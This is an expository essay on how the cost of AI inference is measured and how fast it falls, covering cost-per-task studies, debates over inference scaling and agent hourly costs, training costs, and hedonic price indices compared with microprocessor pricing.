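Suppose an older model answers a question in 500 tokens at $10 per million tokens, which costs half a cent. A newer reasoning model charges $2 per million but uses 10,000 tokens, so its answer costs two cents. The price of an answer has quadrupled even though the price per token has fallen fivefold. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, an earlier set of puzzles from the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3.

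Per-token rates can still be very misleading. In 2026, Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom* reported that GPT-5.6 Luna, at its maximum setting, matched the score that GPT-5.4 had reached on a general capability index about four months earlier. Luna's tokens cost 12.5 times less. At that pace, the price per token would fall nearly 2,000-fold in a year. But Luna needed its maximum setting to match the score, and models generate the most tokens at that setting, so the saving per task may have been much smaller.

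The price per token also understates the fall in cost when a new model needs fewer tokens for the same answer. Measuring the cost per task avoids both errors.

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) calculates the expected cost of one correct answer, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the chance that it succeeds. A model that costs 10 cents per attempt and succeeds half the time costs 20 cents per correct answer, while one that costs 12 cents and succeeds 80% of the time costs 15 cents. This measure needs no threshold, because even a weak model can compete if it is cheap enough. It assumes that the customer can recognise a correct answer, which is reasonable for a program that either runs or doesn't but less so for medical advice. Erol and colleagues also compare the cost of using the best models with the cost of hiring a human expert, and find that common techniques for using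 extra computation on an answer rarely lower the cost per correct answer.

Their results vary by test too. The cost of a correct answer fell 24.5x a year on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and 3.2x a year on the harder AIME 2024.

### *The Price of Progress*

Gundlach and colleagues at MIT published the most thorough study of cost per task in November 2025 and revised it in March 2026. They studied what it cost to run a whole benchmark on each model at the prices of the time.

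Providers don't keep public records of old prices, so the researchers recovered them from the Internet Archive's copies of Artificial Analysis, a website that compares models and their prices. The recovered prices cover April 2024 to November 2025. The researchers used the cheapest provider for each model. They left out prices of zero, which were probably promotions, and price rises caused by a cheap host dropping an old model. To calculate the cost, they multiplied the prices by the number of tokens in Epoch's benchmark records. A model whose price changed appears once for each price. This gave 138 observations of 93 models on GPQA Diamond, 109 on a mock version of AIME (an American mathematics competition), and only 21 on SWE-bench Verified (a test of repairing real software).

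Instead of picking thresholds, Gundlach and colleagues fit one equation to all the scores on a benchmark:

- ln(cost) = b0 + b1 × logit(score) + b2 × t

Here t is time in years, and b2 is the yearly change in the natural log of the cost at a fixed score. A b2 of −1.67 means the cost falls by a factor of 5.3 each year. The logit of a score s is ln(s / (1 − s)). It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where each extra point is harder to gain. Going from 98% to 99% halves the number of mistakes and counts about 18 times as much as going from 50% to 51%.

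The main results use only models on the cost frontier, meaning those that no earlier model had beaten on both cost and score. The table shows the yearly fall in cost, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Benchmark | Cost frontier | All models | Open-weight models on the cost frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3x (2.4 to 11.5) | 3.8x (2.1 to 6.8) | 4.6x (2.2 to 9.6) |
| Mock AIME | 11.7x (5.3 to 25.9) | 7.0x (3.7 to 13.2) | 4.7x (1.9 to 11.3) |
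| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7x (0.7 to 32.2) | 1.6x (0.4 to 6.9) | Too few models |

The paper summarises the frontier results as 5x to 10x a year. The figure for SWE-bench Verified is nearly useless by itself, because its interval includes both rising costs and a 32-fold yearly fall. The other two intervals are probably too narrow. The regression treats every observation as independent, but several can come from the same model, and models from the same developer tend to resemble each other.

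Costs fall more slowly when the sample includes every model, not just those on the cost frontier. The difference in log rates is about a fifth on both GPQA Diamond and AIME. The paper suggests that developers design many models for other purposes, such as fast responses, so they look like poor value on an exam. Selection also contributes, since a model joins the frontier only if it improves on earlier ones in some way. The faster rate applies to customers who shop around for the best deal on this kind of task, while the slower rate better describes what developers release in general.

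The equation assumes that costs fall equally fast at every score. The researchers checked this by splitting the GPQA Diamond results into score ranges and found that it was wrong, because costs fell 31x a year for the highest-scoring models and 1.7x a year for the lowest-scoring ones. The 5.3x figure is therefore an average over very different rates.

That also helps explain why Gundlach and colleagues' estimates are lower than Epoch's 900x. They attribute the difference to having counted the tokens that reasoning models use, started in April 2024 and so missed the technology's first years, and included almost ten times as many models per benchmark. The choice of scores may be a further cause, because they found a rate of 31x for the strongest models, and Epoch's fastest rates were also for scores that had been state of the art only months before.

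### What made costs fall

A price can fall because computers become cheaper, developers find ways to do the same work with less computation, or sellers accept a smaller profit. Gundlach and colleagues separate these causes using open-weight models. Any hosting company can run such a model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the hardware time. If it does, changes in profit margins have little effect on open-weight prices.

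For GPQA Diamond, open-weight costs on the cost frontier fell 4.6x a year. Hardware of a given performance became 30% cheaper a year, a factor of 1 / 0.7, or 1.43. Dividing 4.6 by 1.43 leaves 3.2x a year, which the authors attribute to better algorithms in a broad sense, including better training data and training small models to imitate large ones. The cost for all models together fell 5.3x a year, and dividing this by 4.6 leaves a factor of about 1.2 for shrinking margins.

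Log rates turn these factors into shares that add up:

| Cause | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 0.36 (21%) | 0.36 (15%) |
| Better algorithms | 1.17 (70%) | 1.19 (48%) |
| Competition | 0.14 (9%) | 0.91 (37%) |
| Total | 1.67 | 2.46 |

Algorithmic progress is a little over 3x a year on both benchmarks, but the estimates for competition differ. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference*, an earlier draft by the same team (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues), put the efficiency gain at 3x to 10x a year, so the current estimate is at the bottom of that range.

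The agreement is less solid than it looks. The share for algorithms is what remains after removing the other two, so it includes any errors in them. The 3.2x estimate has a 90% interval of 1.5x to 6.8x. The result also depends on using only models on the cost frontier. With all open-weight models on GPQA Diamond included, costs fell only 1.2x a year, which is less than the fall in hardware prices, and the estimate for algorithms dropped to 0.85x. This is probably because the full set contains many models whose developers were not trying to offer cheap exam answers, rather than because algorithms became worse. Still, "about 3x" describes the best-value models, not the whole field.

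Open-weight models also help show how much of the fall in prices could come from AI companies selling below cost, a discount that investors may stop funding. A constant subsidy lowers prices but doesn't make them fall any faster. For subsidies alone to produce a fall of 5x a year for two years, the ratio of cost to price would have to grow 25-fold. Companies that host open-weight models have less reason to sell at a loss, yet these models became cheaper almost as quickly on GPQA Diamond. Subsidies could explain more of the fall on AIME, where the two rates are further apart.

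It is harder to tell whether a price cut for a single model reflects lower costs or a lower margin. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% on 30 July 2026. *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the cut to a more efficient system. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) cites a 20% reduction in serving costs from one set of engineering improvements. The rest of the price cut must come from other savings or a lower margin. After the cut, Luna was cheaper than Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which it had not been at launch, so competition is a plausible motive. *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* (Hindustan Times) notes more generally that the cost of producing an answer need not fall as fast as its price.

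### Rising bills at the frontier, and progress on a fixed budget

While any given score became cheaper to reach, the cost of running the best model of the day rose 3x to 18x a year, depending on the benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues give an example of how both can happen. If inference becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score requires a hundred times as much of it, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. The range is wide partly because few models set records. Seven did on GPQA Diamond during the period, and five did on each of the other benchmarks.

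To see how much models would have improved if nobody had spent more per answer, the researchers estimate the yearly rise in the logit of the score twice, once ignoring cost and once holding the cost of running the benchmark fixed. For models on the cost frontier of GPQA Diamond, the logit rises by 1.30 a year when cost is ignored and by 0.68 when it is held fixed. A model that starts at 50% would reach 79% after a year at the faster rate and 66% at the slower one. Roughly half of the progress on this benchmark was therefore associated with higher spending.

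That share depends on the trend used for comparison. Among the record-setting models alone, the logit rose by 1.00 a year. Holding cost fixed removes about a third of that progress.

Spending mattered less on AIME and SWE-bench Verified, where holding cost fixed lowered the rate of progress from 2.6 to 2.2 a year and from 1.1 to 0.89 a year, respectively. The best score available below a given price levelled off on GPQA Diamond, but on AIME a model costing $0.10 matched what a $1.00 model had achieved three months earlier. The authors suggest that reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards correct answers, improved mathematics and programming in particular, without directly making models more expensive to run.

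These results don't prove that extra spending caused the higher scores. Newer and larger models tend to have other improvements too, and the regression can't separate their effects from those of size and longer reasoning.

### *The Plunging Price of Thought*

Gundlach and colleagues had 19 months of prices, all from before the 2026 releases. *The Plunging Price of Thought*, a study by Luke Emberson and David Roodman that Epoch AI published in September 2026, has a longer record. It is the source of the 13x a year that Roodman and Bye reported.

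Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* describes a method that again uses fixed thresholds, but measures the cost per question instead of the price per token. It finds the cheapest model that can reach each score at each date, counting all the tokens the model uses. The method covers five benchmarks with data since 2023: GPQA Diamond, a mock AIME, the three easier tiers of FrontierMath, a set of chess puzzles, and a set of puzzles based on unfamiliar games.

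Emberson and Roodman also simulate limits on how many tokens a model may use. If a reasoning model scores 90% when it reasons at length, the cost of that full run overstates what a customer would pay to reach a threshold of 75%. Simulating a limit gives an estimate of the cost and score of a shorter run, so one model can supply several combinations of the two.

They express scores relative to guessing. On GPQA Diamond, where guessing gets 25% of answers right, a score of 75% on their scale means three-quarters of the way from 25% to 100%, or 81.25% correct. This makes thresholds more comparable between multiple-choice tests and tests where guessing is useless.

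Costs fell 47% a quarter on average. The results differ by subject and, even more, by how long ago models first reached the score.

| Costs measured | Fall per quarter | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all five benchmarks | 47% | 13x |
| The two games benchmarks | 39% to 43% | 7x to 9x |
| The two mathematics benchmarks | 50% to 52% | 16x to 19x |
| A newly reached score | 66% | 75x |
| A score first reached two years ago | 32% | 4.7x |

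The average of 13x a year is compatible with the MIT results, despite the different method and period. Measured as a log rate, it is only 4% faster than the 11.7x that Gundlach and colleagues found on AIME and about one and a half times as fast as the 5.3x they found on GPQA Diamond.

An average rate also doesn't show when costs stay flat for long periods, as they can. According to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*, the costs on AIME and the chess puzzles fell fairly steadily, while those on GPQA Diamond alternated between sudden drops and plateaus. On FrontierMath, costs barely changed between 2025 and 2026, then fell sharply in mid-2026. A study that ended in spring 2026 would have reported a much slower fall for difficult mathematics.

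Tom's Hardware also notes that the report's chart covers about five years, although the data begin in 2023 and the earlier part is extrapolated. A 13x annual fall compounds to 370,000-fold over five years, but only to 2,200-fold over the three years that were measured.

### Why the fall slows down

The price of reaching a given score falls by an average of 66% a quarter soon after models first reach it, and by 32% a quarter later on. Both rates can occur on the same date because they apply to scores of different ages, and as long as developers keep reaching new scores, some prices will be in the faster early phase. The slowdown is therefore not evidence that AI progress is slowing, although Tom's Hardware suggests it could be. These two averages also don't show whether the early phase itself is getting slower from one year to the next.

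Emberson and Roodman's possible explanation, which they did not test, is that the first company to reach a new level can charge extra for it, but competitors soon force the price down. The MIT data give this some support. In the middle range of GPQA Diamond scores, the cost of closed models dropped suddenly at a point where the cost of open-weight models did not, which suggests a change in profit margins.

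Scarcity can't be the only reason, because Gundlach and colleagues also found that costs fell faster at high scores than at low ones among open-weight models, where many hosts compete from the start. Part of the explanation is probably technical. The first model to reach a score tends to be inefficient, so developers can cut costs at first by training a smaller model or shortening its reasoning. Later there is less waste to remove. Even a perfectly efficient model has to process the question, so eventually only cheaper tokens can lower the cost.

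The slowdown also varies by subject. It is clear in three of the five benchmarks, so the average pattern of 66% and 32% may not hold for some tests.

### One pair of models against the average

In one of the study's examples, OpenAI's o3 reached the 75% threshold on GPQA Diamond at an average cost of $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached it for $0.0004, a 725-fold fall. At Luna's current output price, $0.0004 buys at most 333 tokens, or a few short paragraphs of reasoning.

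At the average rate of 13x a year, the cost would have fallen about 47-fold in 18 months. The cost for this pair fell roughly 15 times as far. The annual rate of decline depends on both release dates. Pplware says o3 was released on 31 January 2025, while Clubic's *L’IA coûte 725 fois moins cher* places it in the spring. The later date is probably right, because OpenAI released the smaller o3-mini on 31 January and o3 itself on 16 April.

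The size of the fall depends on the end date because Luna's price was cut after launch. Artificial Analysis (2026) lists launch prices of $1 for input and $6 for output on 9 July, five times the prices after 30 July. The $0.0004 probably reflects the lower prices, since the report is from September. If so, the same answer cost about $0.002 at launch, and the cost had fallen 145-fold by then.

| Start date for o3 | Yearly fall to Luna's launch | Yearly fall to Luna's price cut |
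|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2025 | 32x | 82x |
| 16 April 2025 | 57x | 167x |

Moving the start date by eleven weeks and the end date by three changes the answer fivefold. All four rates are still far above 13x, which makes sense because o3's score was new. Suppose the log rate of price decline falls in a straight line from 4.3 a year (a 66% price drop per quarter) to 1.5 (32% per quarter) after two years. A new score would then become about 80 times cheaper in the 15 months from April 2025, or about 130 times cheaper in the 18 months from January. Luna's fall before the price cut was only slightly larger. The example is therefore a fairly typical fall in the cost of a new score, followed by one unusually large price cut. It is a poor guide to what will happen to the same score next, because an answer already costs only 0.04 cents and there is little left to save.

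### Training to the test

Developers may train newer, cheaper models more heavily for popular benchmarks than they trained older, expensive ones. A small model could then match o3's score without matching its ability, which would make the fall in cost look faster than it is. Such unequal training is plausible for benchmarks as old and well known as GPQA Diamond. If developers trained every model equally for the benchmark, the comparison between old and new models would still be fair.

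Emberson and Roodman acknowledge the problem of models being trained for particular benchmark questions, and their data give a rough idea of its size. Tom's Hardware reports that some of the benchmarks contain random elements, which make such training harder, and that costs fell faster on the benchmarks without them. Costs also fell more slowly on games than on mathematics. If such training explained that entire difference, the rate for games would be the true one, and costs would still be falling 7x to 9x a year.

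That isn't a strict lower limit, since a developer could coach a model on chess puzzles too. The gap could also arise without coaching, because customers pay for mathematics and programming, so developers work harder on them. Coaching probably exaggerates the fall, but it would have to be extraordinarily effective to account for most of it.

Even without coaching, test scores tend to overstate how much real work a model can do alone. If a model that matches o3 on an exam makes more mistakes than o3 on a customer's own documents, the customer needs a better, more expensive model and saves less than the study implies. None of the four studies measures how the cost of completed work falls. The MIT result for repairing software comes closest, but it is too imprecise to help.

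### Customers who keep the same model

All four studies describe the saving available to someone who always uses the cheapest adequate model. Customers don't switch that often. As Tom's Hardware points out, a firm has to check that a new model performs as advertised, fit it into its systems, and trust that its price will not rise again.

Suppose the cheapest adequate model becomes 13x cheaper a year at a steady rate, and existing models keep their prices. Compared with a firm that always uses the cheapest adequate model, a firm that switches every quarter will pay about 36% more over time, and one that switches once a year will pay about 2.8 times as much. Because these delays are regular, both firms' costs still fall 13x a year on average.

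A firm that never switches models gets almost none of the savings. Gundlach and colleagues found only one closed model in their data whose token price changed after release, so nearly all the savings came from new models. Luna's price cut is an exception, because existing customers got the lower price without switching.

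## The cost of the newest capabilities

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of the best available result has risen 3x to 18x a year, while every fixed score has become cheaper to reach. Both trends can continue for years. Suppose each level of task needs 20 times as much computation as the one below it, models reach one new level a year, and the cost of any given result falls fivefold a year. Each new level then costs four times as much as the previous one did a year earlier, even as the cost of every level already reached keeps falling.

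| Cost per task | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | $1.00 | $0.20 | $0.04 |
| Level 2 | Not possible | $4.00 | $0.80 |
| Level 3 | Not possible | Not possible | $16.00 |

Each level gets cheaper over time, but the price of the best available level quadruples each year, because each new level takes 20 times as much work as the last, while the cost per unit of work falls to a fifth of what it was the year before. By year 3, level 1 costs 4 cents and the best level costs $16.

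A customer with a fixed budget of $1 per task can afford level 2 about ten months after its release and level 3 about 21 months after its release. New levels come out every 12 months but become affordable only every 22 months. As long as each new level costs more at launch than the last one did, affordable AI drops further behind the best AI, even if costs fall very fast.

### Ord's case that recent gains came from longer answers

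The philosopher Toby Ord thinks something like this has been happening since reasoning models came out. His *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025) compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that he assumes it was built from. The newer model had gone through more reinforcement learning and also wrote far more tokens per answer. To separate the two effects, Ord plotted the newer model's score against the number of tokens it used and read off what it would have scored with answers as short as the older model's.

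| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH level 5, the longest answers used about 30 times as many tokens, so each use cost about 30 times as much.

This comparison covers one pair of models from one company, and the effects of training and longer reasoning are harder to separate than the percentages make them look. The older model would not have gained 28 points just by writing 30 times as much, because long reasoning became useful only with the extra training. Ord accepts this, but argues that most of the improvement has to be paid for each time the model is used.

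Ord (2025), in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, adds that reinforcement learning by itself improves performance little, citing a chart that OpenAI published with o1. Using 100 times as much compute for inference raised the score on AIME from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, developers would need 10,000 times as much training compute to get the same gain as from 100 times as much inference compute.

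### What an AI agent costs per hour of work

*Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, December 2025) examines agents, which are models that carry out long tasks using tools such as a command line. It defines an agent's hourly cost as the cost of attempting a task at its 50% time horizon, divided by the length of that horizon. If an agent spends $20 on such a task, and the task takes a person two hours, its hourly cost is $10.

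Ord took his figures from a METR chart that shows how each model's time horizon grows with spending. At first, extra spending extends the horizon quickly, but the returns shrink and the curve eventually goes flat. The hourly rate is therefore lowest on tasks well short of the longest a model can manage. Grok 4's rate rose from a low of $0.40 an hour to $13 at the start of its final plateau. The rate for OpenAI's o3 rose from a low of $40 an hour to $350 at its full horizon of an hour and a half. A human software engineer cost about $120 an hour.

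GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, or roughly $10 and $240 per task. The longer tasks were less than three times as long but cost about 25 times as much.

Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and expects practical uses to fall increasingly far behind METR's headline trend. He cautions that the chart covers few models, that he did not plot cost against release date, and that METR's prices for the OpenAI models were estimates that may have been several times too high. The figures for o3 and GPT-5, which are the most striking, are therefore the least reliable.

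### Denain's reply

Jean-Stanislas Denain, replying to Ord for Epoch AI in February 2026, accepts much of his argument. He agrees that adding inference often works better than adding reinforcement learning for tasks that a model can already solve with enough effort. He also agrees that reinforcement learning lets models do new tasks largely by making longer outputs useful, and that users must pay for those outputs each time.

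Denain mainly objects that the burden may not last. Every model in Ord's analysis of agents was among the best available when it came out, so the analysis can't show how much cheaper the same ability becomes afterwards. Denain gives the example of FrontierMath, where o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. That is about a ninefold drop in tokens, but each token cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, which is still a rate of about 5x a year.

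From this and other evidence, Denain very roughly estimates that costs generally fall 5x to 10x a year. At the fast end, an AI system that could build a complex piece of software for $50,000 would do it for $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after that. At the slow end, it would still cost $2,000 after two years. The later study by Emberson and Roodman found an average fall of 13x a year, which suggests that Denain's range was, if anything, too low.

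Denain has his own doubts about the trend. Much of the saving comes from distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one. Distilled models seem more brittle, and they do disproportionately well on benchmarks. Models below a certain size also probably can't work well as agents, so the savings may slow.

He is less convinced by the 10,000x figure. OpenAI removed the numbers from the chart's horizontal axis, and Ord had to estimate slopes from a handful of points. Other researchers have found that a better training algorithm can more than double the slope, although they worked at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3.

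Denain's objection holds for any particular task, since a company that can't afford to automate a job today will probably be able to in a year or two. But it doesn't refute Ord's claim that practical use will fall further behind the frontier, because the lag depends on how fast launch costs rise as well as how fast costs fall after launch. In the example with three levels, the delay grew even though costs fell fivefold a year.

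### Dividing the bill by a person's wages

A rising bill is a problem only if it rises faster than the value of the work. Paying $16 instead of $1 is a good deal if it buys two weeks of programming instead of an hour. In a note, Denain credits Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research with a related point, that even the high initial cost of a task should be compared with what a person would charge.

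In 2026, Redwood Research made that comparison with METR's data, dividing the cost of running a model on a task by the cost of paying a person to do it. At the 50% time horizon, models cost about 3% as much as people. At the wage of $120 an hour that Ord used, that is $3.60 for work that would take a person an hour, far below the rates he found for models near their limits.

Redwood also estimated an "affordable" time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time while spending no more than a set fraction of the human cost. The caps ranged from 1/4 to 1/32. If a human costs $120 an hour, the loosest cap allows $30 for a one-hour task and $240 for an eight-hour task, and the tightest allows $3.75 and $30.

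Under these caps, the affordable horizon doubled about every three months. In METR's own trend, which has no such cap, the horizon doubled every 89 days for models released since 2024. If models had handled longer tasks mainly by spending a growing share of the human cost, the caps would have slowed the growth of the affordable horizon. The similar rates suggest that this was not the main reason for progress, at least on METR's tasks.

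The 3% figure is much less certain than the trend. Compared with an expert who already knows the project and needs only a tenth of METR's human time, the model would cost 30% as much, which is above even the loosest cap. The model also fails half of its attempts at this task length, so each success costs about 6% of what a person would charge, plus the cost of any checking. But METR often lets models keep running after their results have stopped improving, which makes them look more expensive than necessary.

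If these errors affected old and new models equally, they would not change the doubling time much. The shortage of long tasks is more serious because it makes the newest models' horizons uncertain, with or without a cap.

### Longer tasks, or more computation for the same work?

The cost of a task can be written as a product:

- cost of task = hours a person needs × hourly wage × share of human cost

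Suppose last year's best model cost $3 to run on a task that takes a person one hour, or 2.5% of a $120 hourly wage. This year's best model costs $24 to run on the hardest task it can do. If that task takes a person eight hours, the cost is still 2.5% of the person's wages and has grown only because the task is longer. Costs can grow this way indefinitely while the model remains cheaper than the person. If the task takes a person two hours, the share has risen to 10%. Two more fourfold increases would take it to 160%, at which point hiring the person is cheaper.

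By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of inference a day at list prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that this spending was doubling roughly every month. At $150 an hour, a researcher's eight-hour day costs $1,200, so the heaviest users' agents would cost an outside customer almost six times as much as the researcher's own time. Total spending doesn't show whether each researcher is handing over far more work or agents are using more computation on each piece of it. Agents across the research organisation ran for 3.1 workdays per human workday, up from less than one before June, so part of the growth clearly came from more agent time. But an agent's workday may produce much more or much less than a person's.

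Better evidence comes from giving several generations of models the same tasks at many different budgets. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, did this at the UK's AI Security Institute with up to 12 models. Newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks in this comparison, were more reliable on five, and used fewer tokens per solved task on four.

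Larger token budgets helped much more on some tests than on others. On FrontierMath, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens per attempt added about 12 percentage points on average, though the researchers used only 12 problems. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, going from 16 million to 30 million added 0.3 points. Newer models also solved hard problems that older ones didn't solve reliably even with millions of tokens, so larger budgets can't explain all of the progress. However, the study measures budgets in tokens rather than dollars and doesn't compare them with the time a person would need, so it can't show whether the models' cost rose as a share of human cost.

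Settling the matter would require data on both human and AI costs. In a survey of ways to measure ability, METR (2026) defines the ratio as the human cost of reaching a given score divided by the AI cost. Redwood's 3% corresponds to a ratio of about 33. If new models handle longer tasks at the same ratio, they are doing bigger jobs. If they improve only at budgets where the ratio is low, the improvement comes from using more computation.

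METR has drawn curves of this kind for one research problem, the NanoGPT speedrun. This is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. From interviews and past entries, METR (2026) estimated that people need about 16 hours, or $2,500, to make training 1% faster. It then had six models work on the problem, spending up to $10,000 on each. The models' gains came quickly at first and then slowed, so at some budget it becomes better value to pay a person. METR calls this budget the expenditure horizon.

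The horizon was zero for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, whose apparent improvements turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 reached $2,300 and Claude Opus 4.8 reached $3,300, the highest of the six. These figures depend heavily on the assumed human cost. If people can make training 1% faster for $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 drops to $120, and if they need $10,000, it rises to $14,400. METR's software was also inefficient, and experiments rather than tokens made up 70% to 90% of most bills.

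Even so, the newer models did better at the same budgets, and higher spending can't explain that improvement. The curves also show why stating an AI system's cost as a single percentage of human cost can mislead. On the same problem, the system can be cheaper than a person for the first $3,000 of work and more expensive after that.

### The cost of training

Training the best models is also getting more expensive. Epoch AI estimates that the cost grows 3.5x a year, compared with 5x for the computation used. The difference is about what better hardware would produce, since a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023. Over a longer period, *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found growth of 2.4x a year since 2016, counting chips, energy and staff, and projected that the largest models would cost over $1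 billion by 2027.

A developer has to pay for training before it can sell the model, and this limits who can build a frontier model. At 3.5x a year, the cost of a leading training run grows 43-fold in three years. A company that could just afford a run at the start, and then doubled its budget every year, could pay for less than a fifth of one at the end. The final training run is also only part of the expense. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's computing budget in 2024 went to experiments.

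Total spending on computing, which includes serving customers, gives a rough idea of the scale of these costs. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that its spending grows fourfold a year.

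Training costs matter less to users than the cost of producing each answer, because a developer can spread them over every use of the model. If a model costs $1 billion to train and processes a quadrillion tokens, training adds $1 per million tokens. With ten times as much use, it adds 10 cents. But an answer that needs 30 times as many tokens costs 30 times as much to produce, however many customers there are. Ord told 80,000 Hours that using more tokens per answer would make access more unequal, and pointed to a new OpenAI subscription at ten times the usual price.

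Users bear some of the cost of training. According to reported figures collected by Epoch AI, Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, against revenue of $4.5 billion. Revenue covered inference, but Anthropic would have had to charge about 50% more for the same amount of use to cover training as well. Investors paid the difference. If they stop, developers will be able to keep training models at this pace only if customers pay higher prices or buy much more.

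## Price indices that adjust for quality

If spending on AI doubles in a year, the change in how much AI customers get depends on prices. If prices fell by 7%, customers bought 2.2 times as much as the year before. If they fell by 40%, customers bought 3.3 times as much, and if they fell 13-fold, 26 times as much. Statistical agencies do this calculation for every industry, dividing spending by a price index to get the volume sold. An index used this way is called a deflator.

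Measured real growth can easily depend more on the deflator than on spending. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that the quality-adjusted output of the AI economy grew by more than 2,500% in each of 2024 and 2025. They attribute this growth to more data centres, more efficient chips and better algorithms. Measured growth would be far slower if an AI answer in 2025 were treated as the same product as one in 2023.

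A statistical agency needs a single deflator for the whole market, including customers who pay for expensive models, and it needs to know how uncertain that deflator is. The price of the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score can't serve this purpose because it covers one product at one level of quality, and Epoch's rates of price decline ranged from 9x to 900x a year depending on the level.

### Matched-model and hedonic indices

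A matched-model index compares each product only with itself. For every product on sale in two consecutive months, the statistician divides the new price by the old one and averages these ratios. This works well for products that don't change, such as sugar. A new product has no earlier price, so it isn't included until its second month, and the index doesn't measure how it compares with the products it replaces. According to Zhu, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics prices software in its consumer price index this way.

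A hedonic index uses a regression to compare different products. For AI models, the equation is:

- ln(price) = α + β × capability + δ(month) + error

The gradient β measures how much more a more capable model costs at a given date. The month effect δ measures how far prices have moved for a model of the same capability, and e^δ is the index. The equation also implies that, from one month to the next:

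- change in δ = change in average ln(price) − β × change in average capability

The index therefore falls if models get cheaper, and also if they get better while the average price stays the same.

Three hypothetical models show the difference. A is a small model and B a large one. In year 2, A's developer replaces it with C, which costs the same as A but is as capable as B.

| Model | Capability | Price in year 1 | Price in year 2 |
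|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | $1.00 | Off sale |
| B | 3 | $4.00 | $3.92 |
| C | 3 | Not yet on sale | $1.00 |

Only B is on sale in both years, so the matched-model index falls by 2%.

For the hedonic index, the gradient β comes from year 1 alone, because B and C are equally capable in year 2. In year 1, two extra points of capability quadrupled the price, so β is ln 4 / 2 = 0.69 and each point doubles the price. Average capability rises from 2 to 3, while average ln(price) falls by 0.01. The month effect therefore falls by 0.01 + 0.69 = 0.70, and the index halves.

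When we track the cheapest model, the result depends on the capability level. The lowest price for a capability of 3 falls by 75%, from $4 to $1, while the lowest price for a capability of 1 doesn't fall. In log terms, these declines are 1.39 and zero. The hedonic result is halfway between them because it averages over the whole range of quality.

The hedonic index also has a weakness, because its regression counts every listing equally, whether or not anyone uses the model. If A had stayed on the price list at $1, the regression would have given a fall of 33% instead of 50%, even though customers would have had no reason to buy A when C cost the same.

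### The same problem with microprocessors

Economists ran into this problem long before language models existed. In 2000 and 2001, Intel cut the list price of every new desktop processor within a year of launching it, as faster ones came out. It did so for about 60% of the processors it introduced from 2004 to 2009, and for only about 20% of those from 2010 to 2012.

In *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) worked out how this affected the official US price index, which uses matched models. They built hedonic indices from Intel's list prices. The table shows the average yearly fall in each index.

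| Index | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official matched-model index | 48% | 26% | 6% |
| Hedonic, by performance, prices from a chip's first year | 42% | 46% | 42% |
| Hedonic, by performance, all prices | 40% | 42% | 27% |
| Hedonic, by technical features, prices from a chip's first year | 41% | 18% | 14% |

As long as Intel kept cutting the prices of old chips, the official index fell at least as fast as the hedonic ones. Once those prices stopped changing, the official index almost stopped falling, although new chips were still getting better. The official figure of 6% is also hard to believe because the average list price of newly introduced chips fell 11% a year between 2000 and 2013, with no sign of slowing, even before adjusting for their higher performance.

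The hedonic rows also differ from each other. Byrne and colleagues prefer to measure quality by how fast a chip completes a standard set of computing tasks. The usual alternative is a list of technical features, such as clock speed (cycles per second). Clock speeds stopped rising after 2004 because the chips produced too much heat, but Intel kept improving performance in other ways. A regression on technical features largely missed these improvements, so it showed prices falling much more slowly.

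Their preferred index also uses only the prices from a chip's first year on sale. After that, the list price may be a poor guide to what people were paying, either because Intel was giving unpublished discounts or because customers had switched to newer chips that were better value. Including the later prices lowers the rate for 2009–2013 from 42% to 27%, for the same reason that leaving model A on the price list slowed the index in the example.

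### What Zhu found for AI

The yearly falls of 42% and 6% for microprocessors are log rates of 0.54 and 0.06. The gap is almost the same for AI, where Zhu found log rates of 0.51 with a hedonic index and 0.07 with a matched-model index. The cause is also the same. Developers rarely change the price of an existing model, and the improvement comes from new models that cost about as much as the ones they surpass.

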